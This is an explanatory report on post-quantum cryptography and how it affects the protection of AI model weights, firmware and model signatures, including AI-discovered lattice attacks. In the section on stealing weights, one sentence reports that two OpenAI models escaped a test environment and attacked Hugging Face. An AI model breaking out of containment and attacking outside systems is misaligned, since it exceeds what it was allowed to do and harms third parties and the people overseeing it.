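SLH-DSA, LMS and XMSS build signatures from hash functions instead of lattices. To sign one bit, a signer can pick two random secrets and publish their hashes. The signer then reveals one secret to sign a 0 or the other to sign a 1, and anyone can check the revealed secret by hashing it. Signing a 256-bit file hash takes 256 such pairs. The signer can use them only once, because two signatures together would reveal enough secrets for a forger to sign other files.

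LMS and XMSS use a more compact one-time scheme and gather many one-time keys under a single public key. The signer hashes the one-time public keys in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains, which is the public key. Each signature includes the few neighbouring hashes that a verifier needs to recompute the public key. This tree of hashes covers 1,024 signatures if it has ten levels and about a million if it has twenty. XMSS mixes a different random value into each hash, so its security proof needs weaker assumptions about the hash function, but LMS is simpler and faster.

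The signer must keep a reliable count of used keys. A signing computer restored from an old backup could use a key twice, and so could two computers holding copies of the same key. NIST therefore requires LMS and XMSS signers to keep their keys in hardware that never exports them.

An SLH-DSA signer doesn't need to track which keys it has used. The tree has at least 2⁶³ positions, so the signer can pick one pseudorandomly for each message, and the keys at the bottom can safely be reused a few times. Signatures are larger and signing is slower than in hash-based schemes that track key use. The standard has "s" versions with smaller signatures and "f" versions that sign faster.

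Hash-based signatures are the safest replacements. To forge one, an attacker would have to break the hash function or exploit a signer's mistake. Cryptographers have studied hash functions for decades, and Grover's algorithm weakens them only slightly. The NSA accepts two hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, for signing firmware and software. According to Bureaucracy Times, the agency's CNSA 2.0 rules for national security systems don't allow a third, SLH-DSA, for any use.

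### Two unfinished standards and the size table

In 2022 NIST also chose Falcon, a signature scheme now called FN-DSA. Its security depends on another structured-lattice problem, NTRU. FN-DSA signatures are little more than a quarter of the size of ML-DSA's, but signing uses floating-point arithmetic that is hard to carry out without leaking the key. NIST has reserved the number FIPS 206 for it, but in a statement of 30 November 2026, a panel of cryptographers still listed only ML-KEM and ML-DSA as NIST's current structured-lattice standards.

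HQC (Hamming Quasi-Cyclic) is the backup for ML-KEM. Its security depends on error-correcting codes. The sender adds more errors than an outsider can remove, but the holder of the private key can remove them. NIST chose HQC in March 2025 and expected a draft standard in about a year. Bureaucracy Times reports that NIST's transition report of October 2026 still lists HQC as under development, and that NIST has no current plans for another key-exchange backup. For now, ML-KEM is the only finished NIST standard for post-quantum key exchange.

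The table gives sizes in bytes. For key exchange, the client sends a public key and the server returns a ciphertext. With X25519, the most common elliptic-curve method, the server returns its own key share instead. Ed25519 is a widely used elliptic-curve signature scheme.

| Algorithm | Use | Public key | Ciphertext or signature | What its security depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 | Key exchange | 32 | 32 | Elliptic curve |
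| ML-KEM-512 | Key exchange | 800 | 768 | Structured lattice |
| ML-KEM-768 | Key exchange | 1,184 | 1,088 | Structured lattice |
| ML-KEM-1024 | Key exchange | 1,568 | 1,568 | Structured lattice |
| X25519 with ML-KEM-768 | Hybrid key exchange | 1,216 | 1,120 | Either one holding |
| HQC, smallest version (unfinished) | Key exchange | About 2,200 | About 4,400 | Error-correcting code |
| RSA-2048 | Signature | About 260 | 256 | Factoring |
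| Ed25519 | Signature | 32 | 64 | Elliptic curve |
| ML-DSA-44 | Signature | 1,312 | 2,420 | Structured lattice |
| ML-DSA-65 | Signature | 1,952 | 3,309 | Structured lattice |
| ML-DSA-87 | Signature | 2,592 | 4,627 | Structured lattice |
| FN-DSA-512 (unfinished) | Signature | 897 | 666 | Structured lattice |
| FN-DSA-1024 (unfinished) | Signature | 1,793 | 1,280 | Structured lattice |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Signature | 32 | 7,856 | Hash function |
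| SLH-DSA-128f | Signature | 32 | 17,088 | Hash function |
| SLH-DSA-256s | Signature | 64 | 29,792 | Hash function |
| SLH-DSA-256f | Signature | 64 | 49,856 | Hash function |
| LMS, 1,024 signatures per key | Signature | 56 | 1,452 | Hash function |
| XMSS, 1,024 signatures per key | Signature | 68 | 2,500 | Hash function |

LMS sizes vary with the settings, and the figure here is for the most compact setting with 256-bit hashes. Keys that can make more signatures add a few hundred bytes.

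These sizes make no difference to a company sending or signing a weight file of many gigabytes, but they matter for short messages. An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes, and an ML-DSA-44 signature is 38 times as long. A standard Ethernet packet carries at most 1,500 bytes, so neither an ML-DSA-44 signature nor an ML-KEM-1024 public key fits in one.

### The lattice result of November 2026

Anthropic gave drafts of its results to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, then published four papers on 30 November. One paper describes the quantum algorithm, and the other three strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased versions of the company's Claude models produced the research.

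The panel mentioned above, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), has 21 members from universities and industry. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out smaller factors, as n raised to the power poly(k) × log n, where poly(k) is a polynomial in the rank k. For a fixed rank, this is quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential.

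Suppose a designer doubled the degree n from 256 to 512 and left the rank alone. In the best earlier attacks, the exponent of the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the lattice, so it would about double. In the new formula, the exponent grows with the square of log n, which would rise by about 27%, from 64 to 81 with base-2 logarithms. A designer who relied on larger degrees for extra security would get much less than expected against a quantum attacker.

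But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add blocks instead, which the new algorithm handles badly. Its running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in an update quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026). FN-DSA is more exposed in principle, because its stronger version doubles the degree from 512 to 1,024. In practice, even 1,024 is far too small for the attack to be worthwhile, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security firm Trail of Bits.

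CIRG estimated how many operations the attack would need against the smallest parameter sets, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, after using AI models to help optimise it. Even with assumptions that favour the attacker, it found that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few. NIST meant ML-KEM-512 to be about as hard to break as AES-128, which takes about 2¹²⁸ guesses on an ordinary computer, so older attacks still need far fewer operations than the new one. The new attack would run for longer than the life of the galaxy, according to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026). Google's circuit for breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve needs about 90 million of its most demanding operations, or roughly 2²⁶.

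Aaronson's first reaction was more alarming. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), written before the paper was out, he concluded that cryptographers could no longer treat the structured problems behind these standards as hard for quantum computers, although he already thought the algorithm impractical. He later wrote that the effect on real encryption depends on whether someone can make the algorithm more efficient at higher ranks. Ryan adds that the modulus q and the size of the errors also strongly affect whether an attack works. CIRG considers it reasonable to expect improvements soon, but does not know whether they will make the standards any easier to break.

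Anthropic also reported finding no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the models searched, and CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each.

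An earlier search of this kind quickly changed one scheme's prospects. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature candidate. Only two months before, NIST had moved HAWK into the third round of its contest for additional signatures, where it was the only lattice scheme among the nine survivors (The Hacker News, 2026). HAWK's designers then withdrew it, according to *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026). Wetmore, who works for the security vendor Entrust, takes the episode as proof that the evaluation process works. That is fair, since HAWK was still a candidate and no production system used it, but human reviewers had missed the weakness through two rounds. HAWK's failure is little direct evidence about the standards, because HAWK depends on a different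 lattice problem from ML-KEM, which has been studied longer and more closely.

According to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes, Anthropic said its algorithm had lowered the company's "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto reports that the company still ranks them among "the strongest public key algorithms available". NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident, which is compatible with Anthropic's view because NIST was judging the standards at their present sizes and Anthropic was talking about the long run. CIRG recommends continuing the migration, since delay would prolong the use of RSA and elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. It also recommends using the highest security level each application can support.

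### Classical attacks on lattices

Anthropic's algorithm needs a quantum computer, but CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. These take "slightly subexponential" time, meaning that the exponent grows a little more slowly than the problem size. The attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that certain logic puzzles always take exponential time to solve.

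*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) derives an attack whose running time has an exponent proportional to N divided by the square root of log N, where N is the size of the problem after the attacker has encoded it. ChatGPT wrote the note, with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. The square root of log₂ N is only 4 at N = 65,536 and doesn't reach 8 until N is 2⁶⁴, so constant factors can easily outweigh the saving. The note does not claim a practical attack, and it gives no size at which the method would overtake existing attacks because the constants are astronomical. Its main derivation also assumes that secrets contain only 0s and 1s and that the modulus q is a power of two, and neither is true of ML-KEM.

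Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, proved that unstructured LWE can also be solved in time 2 to a power proportional to n/ln ln n, under certain conditions on q and the errors. The divisor ln ln n grows very slowly, from about 1.9 at n = 1,000 to about 2.6 at n = 1,000,000. Hu notes that the analysis does not directly apply to ML-KEM. So far, nobody has published a classical attack of this type that reduces the computation needed to break any standard parameter set.

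### The undisclosed discoveries

On 2 December, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office announced discoveries that are separate from the published lattice papers, without disclosing the details. *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that officials described the discoveries as a threat "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", but saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and named no algorithms.

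Later statements have added little. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the confidence NIST expressed on 3 December appears to cover only Anthropic's published work. NIST also said it was reassessing how long quantum-vulnerable algorithms would remain adequate and would soon issue a schedule that retires them sooner, but didn't say whether the undisclosed findings had prompted this. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses "have always existed" but named no algorithms.

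More detail may be slow to arrive. Soghoian understands that the people who know the findings have promised secrecy. He also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already halted the companies' AI research on cryptography and had proposed rules for any that continues, including security clearances and a first look at the results. Outside cryptographers therefore cannot yet check the officials' assurance, and organisations have to choose algorithms without knowing which ones the findings affect.

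### The dispute over hybrids

One way to deal with uncertainty about any single algorithm is to use two. In the common hybrid key exchange, the client sends an X25519 key share and an ML-KEM-768 public key together, and the server answers both. Both sides then derive the session key from the two shared secrets, so an eavesdropper who breaks only one of the algorithms still can't compute it. As the table shows, X25519 adds only 32 bytes in each direction.

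In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested connections that combined X25519 with SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition. In 2022 two researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, found a way to recover a SIKE key in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. Anyone who had recorded the test connections would still have needed to break X25519 to read them.

CIRG encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations, and Anthropic recommends hybrids too. But adding X25519 to ML-KEM would not protect against the threat in Anthropic's paper, a quantum attack on structured lattices. A quantum computer large enough to run even a much improved version of the lattice algorithm could almost certainly also run Shor's algorithm against X25519. X25519 protects against a classical attack on ML-KEM or an error in its software, and only until a CRQC exists. Protection against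 the quantum attack would need a second post-quantum algorithm, such as HQC or one with an unstructured lattice. FrodoKEM, the best-known scheme of the latter kind, sends at least 9,600 bytes in each direction, about twelve times as much as ML-KEM-512. CIRG wants NIST to standardise more public-key schemes with diverse designs, even if they are less efficient.

The NSA is less keen on hybrids, which combine an old algorithm with a new one. CNSA 2.0 allows only ML-KEM and ML-DSA for general use, at their largest sizes, as Valsorda explains. In the December 2024 edition of its CNSA 2.0 FAQ, the agency said it was confident in those algorithms and did not require hybrids, although it accepted them where a protocol or compatibility with other systems made them necessary. It argued that using two algorithms makes a system more complicated and error-prone, and that owners would later have to migrate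 again to remove the old one.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations on 2 December to act on its existing migration timelines. In its earlier guidance, revised in 2024, the NCSC treats hybrids as an interim measure and advises anyone who uses them to plan for an easy move to post-quantum algorithms alone. Its reasons are similar to the NSA's, and it adds that the classical half will provide no security once a CRQC exists. In the same guidance, it recommends ML-KEM-768 and ML-DSA-65 for most uses, one level below what CIRG advises for systems that can handle the largest versions.

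The case for hybrids is stronger for key exchange. X25519 code is mature and already in nearly every TLS library, so including it adds little complexity, while ML-KEM code is newer and more likely to contain mistakes. Fixing a faulty algorithm later would not protect traffic that had already been recorded. Dropping X25519 would take extra work in a second migration, but that can wait until it is convenient, since leaving X25519 in place does no harm.

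Signatures are harder to combine. Adding Ed25519 to ML-DSA-44 makes the signature only 64 bytes longer, but certificates and every device that checks them must handle two keys. Each device must also require both signatures instead of accepting either one. To stay protected even if a CRQC exists and structured lattices are broken, a developer could pair ML-DSA-44 with SLH-DSA-128s, which takes 10,276 bytes for the two signatures, or use a hash-based signature alone.

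## Could recorded model weights be decrypted later?

Someone who records a weight file crossing a network today could later decrypt it with a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) if the connection used RSA or elliptic curves for its key exchange. Nobody has publicly reported a case of encrypted weights being recorded for this purpose. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports an NSA warning that adversaries already collect encrypted data, but the warning as reported names no victims and does not mention models. A wiretap leaves nothing in the victim's logs, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

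### From the training cluster to the robot

Weights are first spread across thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The developer saves them to storage, copies them between data centres, perhaps sends them to a cloud company that sells access to the model, and loads them into other accelerators to run the model. A robot maker also sends them to its robots. The table gives the usual protection at each step, though practice varies between companies.

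| Step | Usual encryption | Public-key step |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Often none between accelerators; some newer chips can encrypt these links | Key exchange, if the links are encrypted. An eavesdropper would have to tap cables inside the building |
| Storage | AES-256 | None, unless someone protected or sent the AES key with RSA or elliptic curves |
| Copies between data centres | TLS, or encryption of the whole link | Key exchange, unless engineers installed the link's keys by hand |
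| Delivery to a cloud partner | TLS, sometimes with a second layer around the file | Key exchange, and sometimes RSA to send the partner the file's key |
| Loading into accelerators | AES in confidential-computing mode, otherwise usually none | Key exchange between processor and accelerator. An eavesdropper would have to tap the inside of the server |
| Download to a robot | TLS over the internet or a mobile network | Key exchange, on the network that outsiders can reach most easily |

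Storage systems usually encrypt each file with its own AES-256 key, called a data key, and then encrypt, or "wrap", the data key with a master key that never leaves a key-management service. If the master key is also an AES key, a thief who copies the disk gets nothing that a CRQC could break. But if a company also wraps the data key with a partner's RSA public key so that the partner can open the file, anyone who kept both the encrypted file and that wrapped key could recover the weights with a CRQC. The same is true for anyone who kept the encrypted file and recorded the data key crossing a network under an elliptic-curve key exchange.

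Many storage services encrypt files at rest but decrypt them when an authorised computer requests them, so only TLS protects the weights on the network. A developer can avoid this by encrypting the file with AES-256 before uploading it and decrypting it only at the destination. Someone who later broke the TLS connection would then still need the data key to read the weights.

Robots make recording easier because the same file goes to every machine. A maker that sends a model to 1,000 robots gives an eavesdropper 1,000 chances to record it, and one is enough. If 999 robots use hybrid key exchange and one runs old software without it, a recording of that one connection could expose the model later. But each robot stores the weights, so someone who steals a robot may be able to extract them without a quantum computer.

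### What an eavesdropper has to record

To decrypt recorded weights later, an eavesdropper needs the encrypted file and the messages that open the connection, including the key exchange. Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026), in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, tested this with ordinary computers. They modified the encryption software to save the secret numbers that a quantum computer would calculate, then tried to decrypt recorded traffic with those numbers alone. They succeeded with TLS 1.2, TLS 1.3, SSH (a protocol that administrators use to control servers and copy files) and QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic.

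In TLS 1.3, an eavesdropper who recovers one secret can decrypt the whole connection, however long it lasts. TLS can change the session key partway through, but it calculates each new key from the previous one. The eavesdropper also needs an exact copy of the opening messages, which take up only about two kilobytes, because both sides calculate the session key partly from a hash of them. A recording that starts after those messages is useless, but one that misses only part of the file still yields the rest of the weights.

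A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. At two bytes per parameter, both figures double. TLS adds about 0.1% to the size, and the recording can't be compressed because encrypted data look random.

Keeping the recording costs very little. Blanco-Romero and colleagues use prices of $12.16 per terabyte per year for cloud storage and $5.25 per terabyte for tape. At those prices, storing a one-terabyte model would cost about $120 for ten years in the cloud, or about $5 for the tape.

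Getting access to the line is harder, and researchers disagree about how much harder. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) says that nation-states "trivially" have network position and storage. Blanco-Romero and colleagues call access to the traffic a substantial requirement and leave its cost out of their model. For a robot downloading weights over the public internet, the first view is probably closer to the truth. A private cable between two data centres is much harder to reach, but documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA and its British counterpart had tapped the links between Google's data centres. Google then encrypted those links.

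The number of key exchanges determines how much work the quantum computer must do. Transfer programs often split a large file over several connections, each with its own key exchange. If a program used ten connections, Google's 18-minute design would need three hours to recover all the keys, and the 10-day neutral-atom design would need 100 days.

SSH can also run a completely new key exchange during a transfer. An administrator who set it to do so every gigabyte would force an attacker to break about 1,000 key exchanges for a terabyte file. That would take about 12 days with Google's design and 27 years with the neutral-atom design. Blanco-Romero and colleagues tested much shorter intervals. Their strictest setting split a 5-megabyte transfer into 37 key exchanges and made the recording only 2.1% larger.

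They recommend post-quantum algorithms as the main defence and frequent key exchange as an extra layer. They also treat an elliptic-curve method as the default in OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH program, but since version 9.0 in 2022 OpenSSH has by default used a hybrid of elliptic-curve and post-quantum methods. Weights copied between two machines with up-to-date OpenSSH should therefore already be safe from later decryption, unless an administrator has changed the settings.

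### Hybrid key exchange in the large clouds

The three largest cloud companies all have post-quantum programmes, but customers can't assume that every transfer is protected. According to Blanco-Romero and colleagues, Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers hybrid TLS on two of its load balancers. Google has added post-quantum cryptography to its internal services, and Microsoft aims to finish its whole transition by 2033. AWS has also supported hybrid connections to its key-management service since 2019, and moved them to ML-KEM in 2025. These connections matter here because they carry data keys.

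Hybrid key exchange only happens if both ends support it. If a company copies its weights with a script that uses an old TLS library, the cloud server will usually accept an elliptic-curve key exchange instead, and the copy will succeed without an error. The company has to check which algorithm each connection used, or configure its own machines to refuse any key exchange that isn't hybrid.

### How long weights stay worth stealing

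Most commercial weights will probably lose their value long before a CRQC exists. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If that gap persists, a thief who decrypts a 2026 chatbot's weights in 2034 will get a model far worse than those anyone can download for free. The gap might not persist, and Raschka's figure doesn't cover models that companies keep for internal use, which could be further ahead.

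Some weights could stay sensitive for much longer, most clearly those of a model that has memorised private data. Language models can reproduce parts of their training text, so a model trained on patient records may have to stay secret for as long as the records do. Blanco-Romero and colleagues put that period at 25 to 50 years for healthcare records and more than 25 years for classified communications. Retiring the model wouldn't help, because the old weights would still contain the records.

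The weights of military models and specialised robot models may also stay valuable for a long time. An enemy with the weights of a drone's vision model could look for camouflage that fools it, and could use that camouflage for as long as the drone flew with that model. A welding robot's model trained on fifteen years of a company's own factory data may have no open-weight competitor. In both cases the owner can shorten this period by retraining the model and retiring the old version.

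It is less clear whether dangerous capabilities are a reason to protect weights from later decryption. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon in 2026 could still help in 2036, and a thief could run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. But if open-weight models catch up within months, the same help would have been available to the thief for years by 2036. Stolen weights would add to the danger only if open-weight developers never reached that capability, or reached it and chose not to release it.

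Weights can also reveal how a company designs its models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, noted that a thief might be able to infer a model's architecture from the structure of its weights. RAND also expected the architecture to be harder to protect than the weights, because it is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer". If a design still gives a company an advantage after ten years, it has probably leaked by some other route.

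These differences matter because, under Mosca's inequality, encrypted data is at risk when x + y > z. Suppose a commercial chatbot's weights need protection for one year (x), which is generous given a three-month gap. If the company takes three years to migrate (y) and a CRQC arrives in ten (z), x + y is 4 and nothing is at risk. Even if the CRQC arrived in three and a half years, only copies sent in the last six months of the migration would be exposed, for at most six months.

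A military robot model might have to stay secret for 20 years, with migration taking four years and the same CRQC arriving in ten. Here x + y is 24 years. A copy recorded today would become readable when the model still had to stay secret for another ten years, and a copy recorded at the end of the migration would become readable with fourteen years left. The owner would have to finish migrating now, and even then could do nothing about earlier recordings except retire the model.

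*Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It expressed both ordinary theft and later decryption as a cost per year of delay, so that a company could rank them together, and applied the method to four public systems. The quantum risk changed the ranking by more than the uncertainty in the inputs only for data that had to stay secret for decades. The parameters were assumed, so the result is better evidence about the kind of data for which quantum risk matters than about any particular company.

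Model weights' short useful life protects them only if an attacker has to wait to decrypt them. If Valsorda is right that 256-bit elliptic curves are already much weaker than cryptographers thought, anyone who knows the method could decrypt recorded weights, including those of this year's best models, without waiting for a quantum computer. That possibility is a better reason to protect commercial weights now than any forecast of quantum hardware.

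### Stealing weights without a quantum computer

RAND identified 38 ways to steal model weights, based on interviews with more than 30 experts and a search for real attacks. These methods include bribing employees, stealing passwords, exploiting software flaws, compromising suppliers and breaking into buildings. Most don't require breaking encryption, and some are cheap. According to RAND, one criminal service charges $400 a month for phishing emails that can get past multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. RAND expects only a few states to be able to break the encryption itself.

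RAND pointed to leaks from Meta and the French company Mistral, and counted at least one of them as the permanent loss of a model that was then among the best. In both cases, the weights had already reached people who were allowed to have them. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked its model.

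More recent incidents involved access to models and servers. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which a contractor's access let an unauthorised group use Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, which is different from having its weights. In July, OpenAI said that two of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, according to the German broadcaster DW. Developers store and share code and model weights on Hugging Face, so an attack on such a site could reach weights without anyone intercepting a connection.

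Competitors can also copy much of what a model does without getting its weights. In distillation, they ask a model many questions and train another model on the answers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information to detect such copying.

For an ordinary thief, any of these routes is better than recording traffic and waiting years for a machine that nobody has built. Recording appeals mainly to a state, which can wait and may already have access to the cables. Recording also carries little risk of discovery, while a bribed employee might talk. As a developer closes the other routes, recording becomes relatively more attractive, so the companies with the best security have the most reason to care about it.

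### What the security standards require

RAND's report became the common reference for protecting weights. It defined five security levels, from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Its overview of the levels includes encryption in transit from SL2 and confidential computing from SL4, but no post-quantum requirement. RAND assessed what attackers could do in 2024, when no quantum computer could break public-key encryption, and that method tends to miss attacks in which someone records encrypted data and decrypts it years later.

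A later RAND report extends the five levels to algorithmic insights, the ideas behind a model's design and training, and lists 44 ways to steal them. For weights, the most direct successor is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026 by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI laboratories and security experts. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of the public, but their draft does not require post-quantum cryptography.

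It requires each connection between sites to pass through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers and both certified to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic equipment. Using two suppliers is a good defence against a mistake in one product. But if both devices use elliptic curves for key exchange, the same CRQC can break both, with only one more calculation for the second device. Certification doesn't rule this out, because NIST still approves elliptic-curve key exchange.

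The draft does reduce what an eavesdropper could record. It keeps the most sensitive weights in isolated "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave. The draft doesn't specify the limit, but at one megabit per second a terabyte would take about 93 days to leave. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as disks. A wiretap on the network would therefore capture prompts, results and research data, but not a complete set of weights. The disks are also safe from a CRQC, as long as nobody sends the disks' encryption keys over an elliptic-curve connection.

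Thiergart and colleagues say the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and they list the security of long-distance links as an open question. They plan to align later versions with the US Department of Defense's rules for cloud systems that hold classified data. The NSA's CNSA 2.0 requirements already apply to such systems, so this alignment could bring post-quantum algorithms into a later version. Adding a post-quantum requirement now would be simpler, since network equipment bought in 2027 may still be in use in 2028 or 2029, when the task force wants SL5 to be achievable.

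Laboratories are probably well below SL5. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at about SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. Neither estimate comes from the laboratories. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard for its more capable models, first applied in May 2025, includes two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. Both measures are aimed at intruders and insiders, although the limits on outgoing data also make large transfers easier to notice.

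Grover and colleagues report that a US executive order of June 2026 requires federal agencies to move key exchange on their most important systems to post-quantum algorithms by the end of 2030. The order does not apply to private companies' models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Is AI About to Break Encryption?* that on 2 December eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, backed the US government's call for a faster move. A security standard for weights could turn that statement of support into requirements that an auditor can check.

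### The signatures behind attestation

Confidential computing keeps weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of a chip, where even the server's administrator can't read them. The owner of the weights first needs proof that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The chip provides this proof through remote attestation, in which it measures its own firmware as it starts and signs the result with a private key. If the signature and measurements are correct, the owner's server releases the key that decrypts the weights.

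These signatures mostly use elliptic curves. Each NVIDIA H100 accelerator signs with its own 384-bit elliptic-curve key, which NVIDIA burns into the chip at the factory. AMD uses 384-bit keys and Intel uses 256-bit keys for the equivalent features of their server processors. Shor's algorithm would break all of these keys.

As with other signatures, the danger is forgery once the signature scheme can be broken. An attacker who had worked out a chip's private key could make an ordinary computer pass as that chip, and the owner's server would then send it the key to the weights. The manufacturer's own signing key would be a better target, because it is used to certify every chip the company has made. The weights at risk are those sent after a CRQC exists, so the three-month life of a 2026 model would not protect a 2036 model.

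Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to have an identity key embedded during manufacturing, which they call the chip's "unforgeable identity", but they don't specify an algorithm. An elliptic-curve key would be unforgeable only until someone builds a CRQC, and a key burned into silicon can't be replaced. Operators could stop trusting the old chips, but they would then have to replace them or give up attestation.

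The draft also warns buyers to raise security requirements with chip makers while a chip is still being designed, because security features take years to develop. The same applies to post-quantum attestation. Data centres replace accelerators far more often than most owners replace industrial robots, so the problem should be easier to fix in data centres, provided buyers ask for ML-DSA or hash-based signatures in time for the generation of chips that will still be running when a CRQC arrives.

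## Could signatures on models, firmware and updates be forged?

A cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) would let an attacker forge updates and model files, but only for devices that still accept the signer's RSA or elliptic-curve key at the time of the attack.

### One update, from build to boot

Suppose a company releases new software for its warehouse robots. A build server compiles the source code and packs the result, perhaps with a new vision model, into a single file called an image. The server hashes the image and sends the hash to a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that holds the private signing key and never exports it. After two employees approve the request, the HSM signs the hash and the server attaches the signature to the image.

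The robots then download the image. It can safely come from the company or from a stranger's copy, because each robot checks the signature. The robot also rejects any version older than the one it runs, since an old image has a genuine signature but may contain bugs that attackers know about. If the image passes both checks, the robot writes it to a spare area of storage and restarts.

More checks follow during startup, in a sequence called secure boot that starts from the chip's root of trust. The processor first runs code in read-only memory, which nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory. This code checks the signature on the bootloader, a small program that loads the operating system, and the bootloader then checks the operating system. Some chips store only a hash of the public key in the root of trust, but this doesn't hide the key from a quantum computer, because each software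 image then has to include the full key.

Updates and secure boot often use different keys, and replacing only one leaves a gap. If only the update key is post-quantum, a robot will reject a forged image from the network, but its startup code will still accept one that someone with physical access has written to storage. If only the boot key is post-quantum, the robot will refuse to start a forged operating system but may still load a forged model file, because boot checks often stop at the operating system. Forged weights can change how a robot behaves without changing its code.

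### When a forgery would work

Suppose a robot maker signs its software with a 256-bit elliptic curve until 2031, then sends out an update that installs a post-quantum key and removes the old one. A CRQC arrives in 2034. Robots that installed the update are safe, even though all their earlier software had elliptic-curve signatures. A robot that sat in a warehouse from 2030 to 2035 still accepts the old key when someone switches it on, so it could install a forgery.

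The attacker also has to get the forged file to each device, but needs to recover the signing key only once. With the 10-day neutral-atom design, reading one recorded connection from each of 10,000 robots would take about 274 years, while recovering the key to forge updates for all of them would take 10 days. If a maker with twenty product lines gave each its own key, an attacker could still recover all twenty in 200 days.

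Attackers have gained access to signing systems without a quantum computer. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes two cases from 2008. Someone broke into the server that signed software for Fedora, a version of Linux, and may have obtained its key. Fedora then sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one. An attacker with the old key could have forged a similar package. At Red Hat, an intruder got the company's system to sign malicious copies of OpenSSH, although special hardware apparently kept the key from being stolen.

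In both cases an intruder had to enter the company's systems, and staff found out. A CRQC owner would need only the public key, which comes with the product, to forge signatures. The HSM and the two employees who approve each release would not prevent this, and the company would have no break-in to discover.

### How developers sign model files

Model signing is newer than software signing. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. A model usually consists of many files, including the weights, settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process. The signing program hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model stays unchanged. A user's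 computer hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

A developer can sign with a private key, a certificate or Sigstore, an open-source signing service. The model-signing software uses Sigstore by default, so developers don't have to guard a key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the process. The developer or training program proves its identity through a login service such as Google's or GitHub's. Sigstore's certification authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links this identity to a new public key. The program signs the manifest and discards the private key, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log that nobody can edit without detection.

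Anyone who downloads the model also gets the certificate and proof that the log contains the signature. The certificate has expired by then, but the recorded time shows that the developer signed while it was valid. The log also lets a company notice signatures it didn't make, if somebody watches for them.

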